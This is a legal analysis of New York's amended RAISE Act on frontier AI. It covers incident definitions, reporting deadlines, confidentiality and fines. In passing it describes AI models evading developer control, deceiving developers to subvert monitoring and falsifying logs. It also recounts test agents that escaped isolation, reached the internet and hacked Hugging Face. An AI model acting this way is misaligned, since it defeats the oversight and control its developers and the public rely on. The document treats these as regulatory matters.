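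The rewrite added to the June bill in other respects. It lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the June bill had no similar requirement. "Watered down" is therefore a fair description of the penalties and the limits on companies, but a poor one of the information the state will routinely receive.

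In the memo he released with the introduced bill, Bores said that AI companies needed to do four things, according to MultiState: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. His list did not include the deployment ban. The amended act includes the safety plan and incident disclosure requirements. The Legislature had already dropped the third-party review and employee protections in June, so Hochul's rewrite did not remove any of the four items outright, although it narrowed the incidents that companies must disclose.

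The sponsors have since tried to restore one of the missing items, third-party verification of compliance. Gounardes introduced a bill on it on 15 May 2026, seven weeks after the second signing. Smith Moses (2026) reproduces the bill's text.

### The second bill

*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) cites a *New York Times* report that Hochul had agreed to sign the original bill and lawmakers had agreed to make her changes the following year. If lawmakers had let the second bill die over the next three months, the June text would have stayed on the books with its deployment ban and its $30 million fines. A9449 appeared in the Assembly on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session opened, and Gounardes introduced the identical S8828 two days later. PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence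 models* records each later step. The Senate Rules Committee approved S8828 by 19 votes to 0 on 20 January, and the full Senate passed it by 58 to 1 on 28 January, the same margin as in June. The bill then spent four weeks in the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 on 25 February and passed it on 11 March.

PRIA lists only one version of the text, the original of 8 January. Neither house amended the bill, so the deal became law as originally drafted. Hochul signed it on 27 March, and a full citation of the RAISE Act now has to include both Chapter 699 of 2025 and Chapter 96 of 2026.

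### The eight days in March

The passed bill's original start date, 19 March 2026, came eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it. The Assembly passed the amendment, S8828, on 11 March, but the Legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until 20 March. Since the governor in practice decides when a bill is delivered, her office could probably have avoided the gap by requesting the amendment a week earlier.

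Whether the June text was in force depends on whether the new start date, which took effect when Hochul signed, is retroactive. The closing sections of S8828, as printed by the New York State Legislature, do not backdate it. New York's drafters usually make a provision retroactive by writing that it "shall be deemed to have been in full force and effect" from an earlier date, and they did not do so here. The most natural reading is that the June text was in force from 19 to 26 March and that Hochul's signature then suspended it until the date its repeal takes effect.

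The new article takes effect on the same date as the 2025 law, so if that law had already taken effect on 19 March 2026, one could argue that the new article did too. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because it would make the change of date pointless.

For those eight days, large developers were formally subject to the deployment ban, the higher fines and the broader reporting duty. Because they had 72 hours to report an incident, only incidents discovered in roughly the first five days had a deadline before Hochul's signature suspended the duty on 27 March. If a thief had copied the weights of a dangerous model on 20 March and the developer had noticed at once, its report would have been due on 23 March. For an incident discovered on 25 March, the deadline would have been 28 March, a day after the suspension.

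There is no public sign that any developer filed a report under the June text or that the attorney general tried to enforce it, although a company could have filed one without announcing it. Most advisers had told companies to expect the later effective date. On the day of the first signing, Bloomberg Government gave the date as January 2027. Deschamps Marquis (2026), in *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law*, gave 1 January 2027 in an article dated 17 March, two days before the original effective date. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, was an exception. In late January he urged in-house lawyers to prepare for a "2026 effective date", which was correct under the law as it then stood.

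Digital Policy Alert, the only tracker that recorded the event, described it incorrectly. Its entry for 19 March states that the RAISE Act entered into force "with a grace period", but it describes provisions of the amended act, such as the $500 million revenue test and the disclosure statements. Hochul had not yet signed those provisions, and the June text, which did take effect that day, had no grace period.

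## The reporting duty in the amended act

The amended act puts the duty to report in section 1422 of the General Business Law and defines its terms in section 1420. The codified text of the duty, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), matches the bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, in every subdivision, including one with what looks like a wrong section number. The codified definitions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, also match the bill.

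### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of the duty turns on the phrase "catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of these things:

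- giving someone an expert's help in making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets both the scale and the conduct requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists them as alternatives, which would wrongly make expert help with a chemical weapon a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only three people.

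Evasion of control, which was not in the passed bill, is the broadest item on the list because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model running part of a power grid stopped responding to its operators' commands and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the event would fit the definition even if no crime was involved.

Property includes intangible property, but section 1423 excludes any fall in the value of equity. If a model destroyed a bank's records, the loss of the records would count toward the $1 billion, but the drop in the bank's share price would not.

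The act also excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk, but a developer cannot excuse its model's advice by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same advice. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

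Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, says in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the words "foreseeable" and "material" give companies flexibility to set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. That flexibility is reasonable when a company is planning its tests, but it works less well for incident reports, because the state would particularly want to hear about a disaster that nobody foresaw.

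### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report an event only if it is one of the four kinds in the table. Two require death or bodily injury, one requires harm of some sort, and one requires no harm.

| Kind of incident | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury as a result |
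| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm as a result, which can be to property alone |
| Loss of control | Someone loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the manner must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

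The act sets no minimum number or severity for "bodily injury", so one broken wrist is enough to require a report if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control over a model. The threshold is much higher when an ordinary customer misuses a model. If a paying customer uses one to make a poison and kills five people, the developer probably has nothing to report, because nobody accessed the weights without permission, the model did what its user asked, and five deaths fall far short of a catastrophe as the act defines it.

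The amended act does not make clear how much harm a catastrophe must involve. If a terrorist used a model's expert help to release a nerve agent in a crowded station, and a guard's quick action limited the toll to 12 deaths, the developer could argue that the risk had not materialized, because the definition describes a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The state could answer that the risk lay in releasing the agent, which happened, and that the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. The developer's argument is closer to the wording, but the state's is closer to the law's purpose, so a cautious company would report the incident.

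The act does not define "loss of control" or specify whose control matters. An AI agent that ignores its operator's order to stop is an easy case. It is harder to classify a warehouse robot that runs on a frontier model, misjudges a distance and hits a worker, because the model has made a mistake but nobody has tried and failed to stop it.

The deception category has the most conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count, and it must do so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If engineers test whether a model will falsify its activity logs, and it does, they don't have to report it. But if the model falsifies its logs during a test of its programming skill, the developer must decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic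 risk.

The word "materially" addresses a complaint that even a tiny increase in risk might have counted under the passed bill. Borgia told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the new wording offers "a bit more certainty" about what is reportable, but Vivek Mohan, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, said it was unclear how the state would enforce standards this imprecise.

### When the 72 hours begin

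Section 1422 gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting from either "a determination" that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Only the first trigger differs from the passed bill, where it was learning of the incident. The change matters because a determination requires a decision, which a company can delay, whereas learning of an incident does not.

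Summaries of the law differ on what starts the reporting deadline. Hochul's approval memorandum and the summary that Davis Wright Tremaine published after the December signing mentioned only the company's determination that an incident had occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum mentioned only a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A compliance officer who relied on the governor's memorandum could conclude that the company has no deadline until it makes that determination.

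The statute does not specify which event governs when the two fall on different days. Because "or" joins the deadlines, a company could argue that meeting either one is enough, and it could cite the governor's memorandum in support. It could add that a court should not impose a penalty under ambiguous text.

The better reading is that the earlier event governs. A developer normally has good grounds for believing that an incident has occurred before it formally concludes that one has. If it could always wait for the conclusion, the reasonable-belief trigger would matter only to developers that never reached one, and even they could claim to be still deliberating. Courts try to avoid readings that give a clause so little effect. The Legislature also found that authorities need to hear of incidents promptly, and a deadline that the developer controls would be hard to reconcile with that finding.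 The memorandum is weak evidence against this reading, since it summarized an agreement in a few lines and the Legislature then enacted fuller wording.

The determination still matters in one situation, when executives decide on weak evidence to treat an event as a critical safety incident. The 72 hours then start from that decision, even though the facts alone might not yet support a reasonable belief.

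Both triggers refer to an incident that "has occurred". Compromised weights and loss of control count as incidents only once somebody is hurt. If weights are stolen, the 72 hours therefore start only when the developer learns that the theft led to an injury, which may be weeks after it discovers the theft.

### From first alert to filing

In this hypothetical case, an intruder steals a model and a hospital patient is later injured. The dates fall in March 2027, when the act will be in force.

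| Date and time | Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 8 a.m. | Software flags an unusual transfer from a server that holds the model's weights | None |
| Wednesday 3 March | The developer's investigators confirm that an intruder copied the weights | None, because nobody is hurt |
| Friday 12 March | A cyberattack disables a hospital's systems, and a delay in treatment injures a patient | None, because the developer does not know of any connection |
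| Tuesday 16 March, 2 p.m. | The hospital sends the developer files showing that the attackers used the stolen copy | The facts now support a reasonable belief, so 72 hours begin |
| Friday 19 March, 10 a.m. | The developer's incident committee determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | A separate 72 hours begin, ending on Monday 22 March at 10 a.m. |
| Friday 19 March, 2 p.m. | The first 72 hours end | The report is due, if the earlier event governs |

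The committee has four hours to file after reaching its decision. If it only had to meet the later deadline, it would also have the weekend. Under the passed bill, the theft alone could have started the reporting period at the beginning of March, if the stolen model was dangerous enough.

The injury must result from the theft, and the facts that emerge on 16 March leave room to dispute whether it did. The developer's lawyers might point out that the attackers could have broken into the hospital without the model, or that the patient was already very ill. But the act does not require certainty, and files showing that the attackers used the stolen model would probably persuade most people that it contributed to the injury.

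Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that companies may find the 72-hour deadline difficult because there is usually "lots of chaos" while they work out what went wrong. But the report can be brief. The developer has to explain why the event qualifies, but not how the intruder got in. Mohan advised setting up internal channels in advance so that news of an incident reaches senior managers in time. In the example, if an engineer received the hospital's files and first mentioned them at the following Monday's meeting, the developer would already have missed the deadline.

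### Imminent danger and the 24-hour notice

A developer must alert an authority within 24 hours if it finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The authority must suit the nature of the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, but the act does not name a single recipient or prescribe a form for the notice. A developer might notify the FBI of an attack on a hospital, for example, or the local emergency services of a toxic gas release.

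Lawyers disagree about how this notice relates to the 72-hour report. Davis Polk and the Future of Privacy Forum describe the 24-hour limit as a shortened version of that report's deadline. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) treat the notice as an additional step in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, writing that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the new DFS office within 72 hours.

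The act's wording gives some support for treating the notice as a substitute, because the 72-hour duty is "subject to" the paragraph on imminent danger. But that paragraph concerns a different recipient, and nothing in it excuses the developer from reporting to DFS. If the notice replaced the report, the office might never hear directly about the most dangerous incidents. Pozza and colleagues' reading is therefore more convincing.

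If the hospital's files also showed that the attackers were about to strike a second hospital, the developer would have to alert an authority by 2 p.m. on Wednesday 17 March and would still have to send DFS its report by Friday.

The duty has a gap because it applies only when the danger comes from a critical safety incident. On 3 March the developer knew that an intruder had its model. Even if it had also learned that the intruder planned an attack for the next morning, the act would not have required it to warn anyone, because nobody had yet been injured and so no critical safety incident had occurred. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and section 1424 preserves duties under other laws. The 24-hour rule can still lead to a warning before anyone is hurt in deception cases, which do not depend on injury, and it can limit further harm after a first injury.

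### The contents of a report

Section 1422 sets out the contents of a report indirectly, by requiring the office to create a reporting mechanism that covers four items. The date, the reasons and the short description carry over from the passed bill. The fourth item, whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, is new.

Internal use matters because a developer's most capable model is often not yet public. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that such models sometimes run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Narayan's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from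 one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The act does not define internal use, so it is uncertain whether a test of this kind would qualify. It seems that it would, because the developer was running its own unreleased model on its own systems. That question matters only if the event was a critical safety incident. The exception for tests would probably not apply, since the agents' test concerned hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. But it would still have to be shown that the agents had deceived OpenAI and had not merely found an opening in its defenses.

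A developer that discovers more information after filing "may" file an amended report, but is not required to. This makes it easier to report early, because a company can send what it knows on the third day and correct it on the tenth. However, if the developer in the hospital case learned on 24 March that one of its own employees had helped the intruder, section 1422 would not require it to report this. The office could require such updates, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the further reporting requirements that the office may consider.

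### Who must report, and who must send quarterly summaries

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents involving its own frontier models. Davis Polk's section on incident reporting assigns the duty to "large developers", but the statute does not limit it to them. Enforcement is weaker against smaller firms because the attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers.

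Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, host or build products on other firms' models are not frontier developers. If a logistics company rents a model to direct its vehicles, loses control of it and injures someone, the company has no duty to report. The model's developer must report the incident, but only once it learns what happened, which may never happen. Members of the public can also file reports, so the injured person or an employee of the logistics company could alert the office.

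Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. A developer can follow a different schedule if it is reasonable and the office agrees. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider asking for a schedule with fewer summaries.

This duty covers "any assessment" that exists, so on its own it does not force a company to assess anything. But a large developer must also have a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe in detail how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and the developer must then do what it describes. How much a company has to send the state therefore depends on how much assessment it promises. If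 it promises monthly assessments, for example, it has to carry them out and summarize them for the state.

The summaries could make incident reports more useful. A report that a model has deceived its developer is much easier to understand when the office receiving it already has a year of summaries on what that developer's internal models can do and how the developer monitors them. The office would not have that background for a small developer's report.

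### What happens to a report after filing

The office must review every incident report from a developer, and it may review reports from the public. The act sets no deadline for the review and does not require the office to reply, investigate or order any remedy.

The office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other "governmental entities". In deciding, it can weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing risk, legal obligations, the need to coordinate with other agencies and the availability of information. It may also consider risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It must consider sending reports to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it does not have to send them.

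The attorney general's position is therefore weaker than under the passed bill, which had developers report directly to that office. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will depend partly on DFS for information. For example, to prove that a company failed to report an incident, it will need to know what the company reported to DFS.

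The act does not limit "governmental entities" to those in New York, so the office could warn a federal agency or another state. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would not require new legislation. Such sharing could be important if, for example, a model stolen in California were used against a hospital in Ohio.

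Reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law), which gives anyone the right to request a state agency's records. The exemption also covers reports that the office shares with other agencies. But New York can grant exemptions only from its own law. If the office sent a report to Ohio or to a federal agency, that government's public records rules would apply to the copy, so the office has good reason to agree on confidentiality terms before sharing anything.

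From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, other information relevant to model safety, and any recommended changes to the law. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It goes to the governor, the temporary president of the Senate, the speaker of the Assembly, the minority leaders of both houses, and the senior members of two legislative committees. The act does not require the office to publish it. California's first report of this kind is due a year before New York's, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

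Anonymity will be hard to achieve because so few companies develop frontier models. If the office reviewed 40 incidents in a year, it could publish totals without identifying any developer. If it reviewed only one, such as a hospital attack involving a stolen model that newspapers had already covered, even a single line in a table would identify the developer. The office might then have to either reveal the company or publish almost nothing.

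### The apparent mistake in subdivision 6

Subdivision 6 of section 1422 exempts incident reports submitted under "this section" and internal-use risk reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from the Freedom of Information Law. But section 1422 itself requires developers to send the internal-use summaries. Section 1421 covers safety plans and the reports that accompany new models, which developers have to publish anyway.

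The cross-reference error probably arose when New York's drafters adapted California's text and moved a provision without fully updating the reference to it. California's equivalent clause, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts internal-use reports made under section 22757.12, the section before the one on incident reporting. New York's section 1421 also comes just before its incident reporting section, but the duty to send the summaries moved into the later section while the cross-reference still points to section 1421. The same number appears in A9449 and in the code, so the error originated in the bill, not when it was copied into the code.

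Read literally, the clause protects internal-use reports that section 1421 does not require and leaves the quarterly summaries without an express exemption. The Legislature could remove the doubt by changing one number in the clause. A journalist could request a summary and argue that the Legislature had not exempted it, but the argument would probably fail. Section 1422 requires a confidential channel for the summaries and directs the office to limit access to authorized staff, which would make little sense if anyone could obtain them on request. The Freedom of Information Law also separately protects trade secrets, although that protection might not cover every page of a summary.

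### Confidentiality or publication

The case for confidentiality is strongest in the days after an incident. A report on stolen weights may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and a report on deception may describe a way to evade monitoring that would work elsewhere. Publishing either could help another attacker. Early reports will also sometimes be wrong, because the act requires developers to report on a reasonable belief. If each report became public within a week, companies would have a reason to wait for more evidence, or to word their reports so cautiously that the state learned little.

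Confidentiality also has drawbacks for safety. The office can share reports with governments, but section 1422 gives it no power to share them with other developers. If one company found that its model had escaped monitoring by exploiting a flaw in widely used software, its competitors might be running the same software without knowing about the flaw. The company could warn them itself, but the act would not require it to.

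Outsiders will also find it difficult to judge whether the office does its job. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) stresses that the public will not see the incident reports. Nobody outside government will be able to compare a company's report with its public statements or check whether the office responded to a serious warning. Agarwal told the Cybersecurity Law Report that whistleblower protections are especially valuable where companies might not be forthcoming about incidents, and the RAISE Act has none.

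Under the act, the public gets safety plans and reports on new models, while incident reports go to officials. The findings at the start of the act suggest that the Legislature intended this division. One finding calls for mandatory disclosures to inform "the government and the public", but the next, on incident reports, mentions only the government.

This division is easy to defend when a report is new, but much harder after a few years, when the developer should have fixed the weakness and other companies and researchers could learn from a detailed account of what went wrong. The act sets no end date for the exemption from the Freedom of Information Law, but it leaves the office two ways to release more. Although the exemption removes the public's right to demand an incident report, section 1422 does not expressly forbid the office to publish one on its own initiative. Section 1429 also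 lets the office consider new "publication requirements", so it could propose a rule that developers publish an account of each incident once they have repaired the fault.

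## Penalties and the attorney general

Incident reports are confidential, and outsiders will rarely know that an incident has happened, so compliance depends heavily on what a developer risks by not reporting. Under every version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general enforces the reporting duty by suing the developer for a fine. The 2026 amendments lowered the maximum fine and changed which companies can be fined and what else a court can order.

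### Three formulas for the maximum fine

Under the introduced bill, as the New York State Senate printed it in March 2025, a large developer could owe a fine for a first violation of up to 5 percent of the total cost of the computing used to train its frontier models, and up to 15 percent for any later violation. The possible fine therefore rose with each new model. The company itself reported the total to the attorney general each year, which gave it a reason to estimate low, but it had to use market prices and the bill prohibited knowingly false figures. A company that punished an employee for disclosing a danger could also owe that employee up to $10,000 per violation.

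The passed bill replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended act reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. In all three texts, the maximum for a later violation was three times the maximum for a first. Hochul's opening proposal would have set a $1 million maximum for any violation, first or later, the same as California's limit.

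The table gives the maximum penalty for a first violation, then for a later one. It assumes the company also has enough revenue for the amended act's fines to apply.

| Total computing cost of the company's frontier models | Introduced bill | Passed bill | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million, then $15 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| $200 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
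| $1 billion | $50 million, then $150 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first two schemes set the same maximum penalty for a company that had spent $200 million. The switch to fixed amounts raised the maximum for companies that had spent less, doubling it for one that had barely spent enough to count as a large developer. It lowered the maximum for companies that had spent more, cutting it to a fifth for one that had spent $1 billion.

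The amended act's maximum fines would equal the introduced bill's only for a company with $20 million in computing costs. Every large developer covered by the introduced bill had higher computing costs than that, so the amended act's maximum fines are lower for all of them.

### The fines compared with revenue

The revenue threshold for the amended act's fines is $500 million a year. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, or about 17 and a half hours' worth. The $3 million maximum for a later violation is 0.6 percent, or a little over two days' worth.

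Suppose instead that a leading laboratory has revenue of $50 billion a year. It would take in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, $3 million in about half an hour, and the passed bill's $30 million in about five hours. The introduced bill's percentages would have scaled better with revenue. If the laboratory had spent $10 billion training its frontier models, 15 percent of that would be $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of its yearly revenue.

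Law firms have described the final amounts differently. Davis Wright Tremaine called them "significant" and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* called them "still substantial", while Berman and Oberfield called the stakes "modest". "Modest" seems right for the companies that can owe them, which all have more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that fines start at that amount. A judge could impose less, such as $20,000 for a report that arrived an hour late.

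### Who can owe a fine, and for what

Under the passed bill, the attorney general could seek a fine for breach of any duty in section 1421, which included the ban on deploying dangerous models as well as the reporting duty. The amended act lists the failures that can lead to a fine, in the New York State Senate's *Violations*, the codified text of section 1427. A large frontier developer can owe one if it:

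- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
- fails to comply with its own safety plan.

A late report should count as a failure to report, because section 1422 sets the deadline. It is slightly less clear whether missing the 24-hour warning about imminent danger also counts. The act requires a developer to "disclose" the danger to an authority, while the penalty section refers to failing to "report" an incident, so a developer could argue that failing to disclose is not failing to report. But the warning is in the same subdivision as the 72-hour report, and a court would probably treat both as reporting duties.

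The amended act extended the reporting duty, but not the fines, to smaller developers, as EconoTimes also reports. A smaller company that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but owes no fine under section 1427.

The exemption could matter for companies that spend heavily on training before they have much to sell. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a likely example of a developer doing large training runs without revenue. The passed bill would have exposed such a company to the full $10 million penalty once it met the computing thresholds.

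The revenue test can also delay a fast-growing company's exposure to fines, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a developer and its affiliates had $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, the developer would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, so the attorney general could not fine it for hiding an incident in November 2027.

The exemption answers one criticism of the June bill. According to the Reason Foundation, Jack Clark of Anthropic had warned that some of the bill's key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", which raised concerns that expansive enforcement would catch smaller developers. A small developer no longer faces a fine for misjudging an unclear definition, or for understanding it and choosing not to report an incident.

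### False statements

The version of the bill that passed, New York State Senate print B, barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required, including incident reports. To win such a case, the attorney general would have had to prove what the company knew.

The amended act has no such requirement. It prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety plans. Both rules exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

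The amended rule on false statements is stricter about carelessness than the one in the passed bill, even though the maximum fine is a tenth as large. For example, a developer might announce in good faith that its new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. But its testers had accidentally tested an older model, and nobody noticed that the results named the wrong version. Under the passed bill, the developer would not have broken the rule, because it did not know that the statement was false. Under the amended act, good faith alone is not enough, and a court could find that failing to read the results properly was unreasonable.

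The amended rule also extends beyond official documents to interviews and testimony, but it covers fewer subjects. If a developer put a false date in an incident report to hide that it had filed a week late, the lie itself would have violated the passed bill. Under the amended act, the developer could argue that the date of an accident that injured one worker is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would then have to sue over the late filing instead.

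The amended rule does not mention omissions either. A developer that leaves out a fact breaks the rule only if the omission makes its statements misleading.

### Court orders

Besides monetary penalties, the passed bill let the attorney general seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, or a declaratory judgment, which is a court ruling on what the law requires. For example, if a developer refused to report a stolen model because it thought the theft had not increased the risk of critical harm, the attorney general could have asked the court to declare the theft reportable and order the developer to report it. The ruling would also have helped other developers interpret the law.

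Section 1427 provides only for fines. A court deciding whether to impose one would have to rule on whether the event was reportable, and that ruling would provide some guidance, but the section does not expressly empower the court to order the report. The act also does not specify whether a developer that pays the fine but still does not report the event commits a second violation.

The attorney general may have another way to get an injunction, under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*). That section lets the attorney general seek an injunction, restitution and damages against any person who repeatedly or persistently breaks the law in business. It also allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas, which would help an office that no longer receives incident reports directly. Under section 1424 of the amended act, in the New York State Senate's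 text, the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

On this reading, a court could order a developer that had hidden several incidents to report them. Since section 63(12) applies to "any person", the attorney general might also use it against smaller developers, which cannot be fined under the act.

The attorney general seems to have the stronger argument for using section 63(12), because that section is written in general terms and section 1424 preserves existing remedies. A developer would object that the Legislature deliberately removed injunctions from the RAISE Act. It could also point to another article of the General Business Law, on the New York State Senate's website, which expressly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12), and argue that lawmakers would have included a similar clause in the RAISE Act if they had wanted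 that section to apply. Section 63(12) would be much less useful for a single missed report, since the attorney general would have to show repeated or persistent illegality.

When the attorney general has authority to sue, section 63 also lets the office settle by accepting a company's written promise to stop the violation, called an assurance of discontinuance. If the company breaks that promise, evidence of the breach is enough to establish a violation unless the company rebuts it. A developer with a history of late reports might accept such terms to avoid a public trial.

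### Private lawsuits and blaming others

Neither the passed bill nor the amended act gives private individuals a right to sue over violations. If a developer failed to report a loss of control that injured one person, and the same model later injured another, the second person could not sue for breach of the RAISE Act. That person might still have a claim such as negligence, because both texts preserve duties and remedies under other law.

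Both texts also let a developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. The passed bill already had this defense, although Berman and Oberfield's account suggests that Hochul secured it. The introduced bill lacked it and voided contract terms that would have shifted liability for a developer's violations onto its customers. The Legislature had removed that provision by June.

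The clause gives developers little help in a case about a missed report. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the thief caused the injuries. But the thief's guilt doesn't excuse a missed deadline, because the developer alone decides whether to file its report. The amendments made this clearer by changing what the clause covers. The passed bill's version covered harm resulting from "a violation of this article" as well as from critical harm, while the amended version mentions only catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

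### The arguments over low maximums

One argument for modest fines is that companies have only 72 hours to make difficult judgments, such as whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. If a wrong answer could cost $30 million, companies might report every minor fault, and the state could miss the serious incidents among them. This is a good reason to be lenient about honest mistakes but a weaker one for a low maximum fine, because the passed bill already tied fines to the severity of the violation. A judge could have imposed a small fine for a mistake and a large one for deliberate concealment.

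A coalition letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, also warned that the bill could divert resources from research to compliance. This objection is more about the law's duties than its fines, since a company that complies pays no fine.

The amended act is somewhat tougher than the $1 million figure suggests, because the maximum penalty rises for repeat violations. A developer that hid five incidents could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four, a total of $13 million. Under the passed bill, the maximum would have been $130 million. A single incident could also lead to several violations. If a developer failed to report an incident, publicly denied it and ignored the response procedure in its own safety plan, and the court counted each failure separately, the maximum would be $7 million.

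These totals depend on what courts treat as a "subsequent" violation. The act does not specify whether the term covers any later violation or only one that follows a case the attorney general has already won over an earlier violation. Under the second reading, five hidden incidents that came to light together would bring at most $5 million in penalties.

The act also has no daily fine for a missing report. Its only daily fine, $1,000 imposed by DFS, is for failing to register or to correct false registration details. By contrast, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*, which covers operators of AI companions, allows fines of up to $15,000 a day as well as injunctions. At that rate, a fine would pass $1 million on the 67th day. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that is already a month late may gain little by filing, except that a judge could treat a longer delay as more severe.

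A company may fear damage to its reputation more than the fine. Incident reports are confidential, but a lawsuit would ordinarily be public, and a bank or hospital might hesitate to buy from a company accused of hiding a dangerous failure. Losing one large customer could cost more than $3 million. But this threat works only if the state finds out about the failure, and it is weakest for companies with few customers, many of which are also too small to fine.

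The fine needed to encourage reporting also depends on the chance of discovery. A developer might expect that reporting an incident would delay a product and cost it $20 million. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the state would discover a failure to report, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper. Neither the passed bill nor the amended act allows that much for one violation. If the chance were four in five, a fine of just over $25 million would be enough, which is within the passed bill's maximum for a later violation. The introduced bill's yearly audits would have raised the chance of discovery, so removing them may have weakened the incentive to report as much as lowering the fines did.

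### The attorney general's AI unit

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which could improve the state's chances of finding and proving violations. James (2026) described it in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* as part of her office's Economic Justice Division. It will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology and lend expertise on AI to other divisions. She listed its subjects as data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity, online safety and "other critical issues".

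Her summary did not mention the RAISE Act, but the unit will lead the act's enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. StateScoop quotes James as saying that the unit will help ensure that AI is developed "safely and for the benefit of all New Yorkers".

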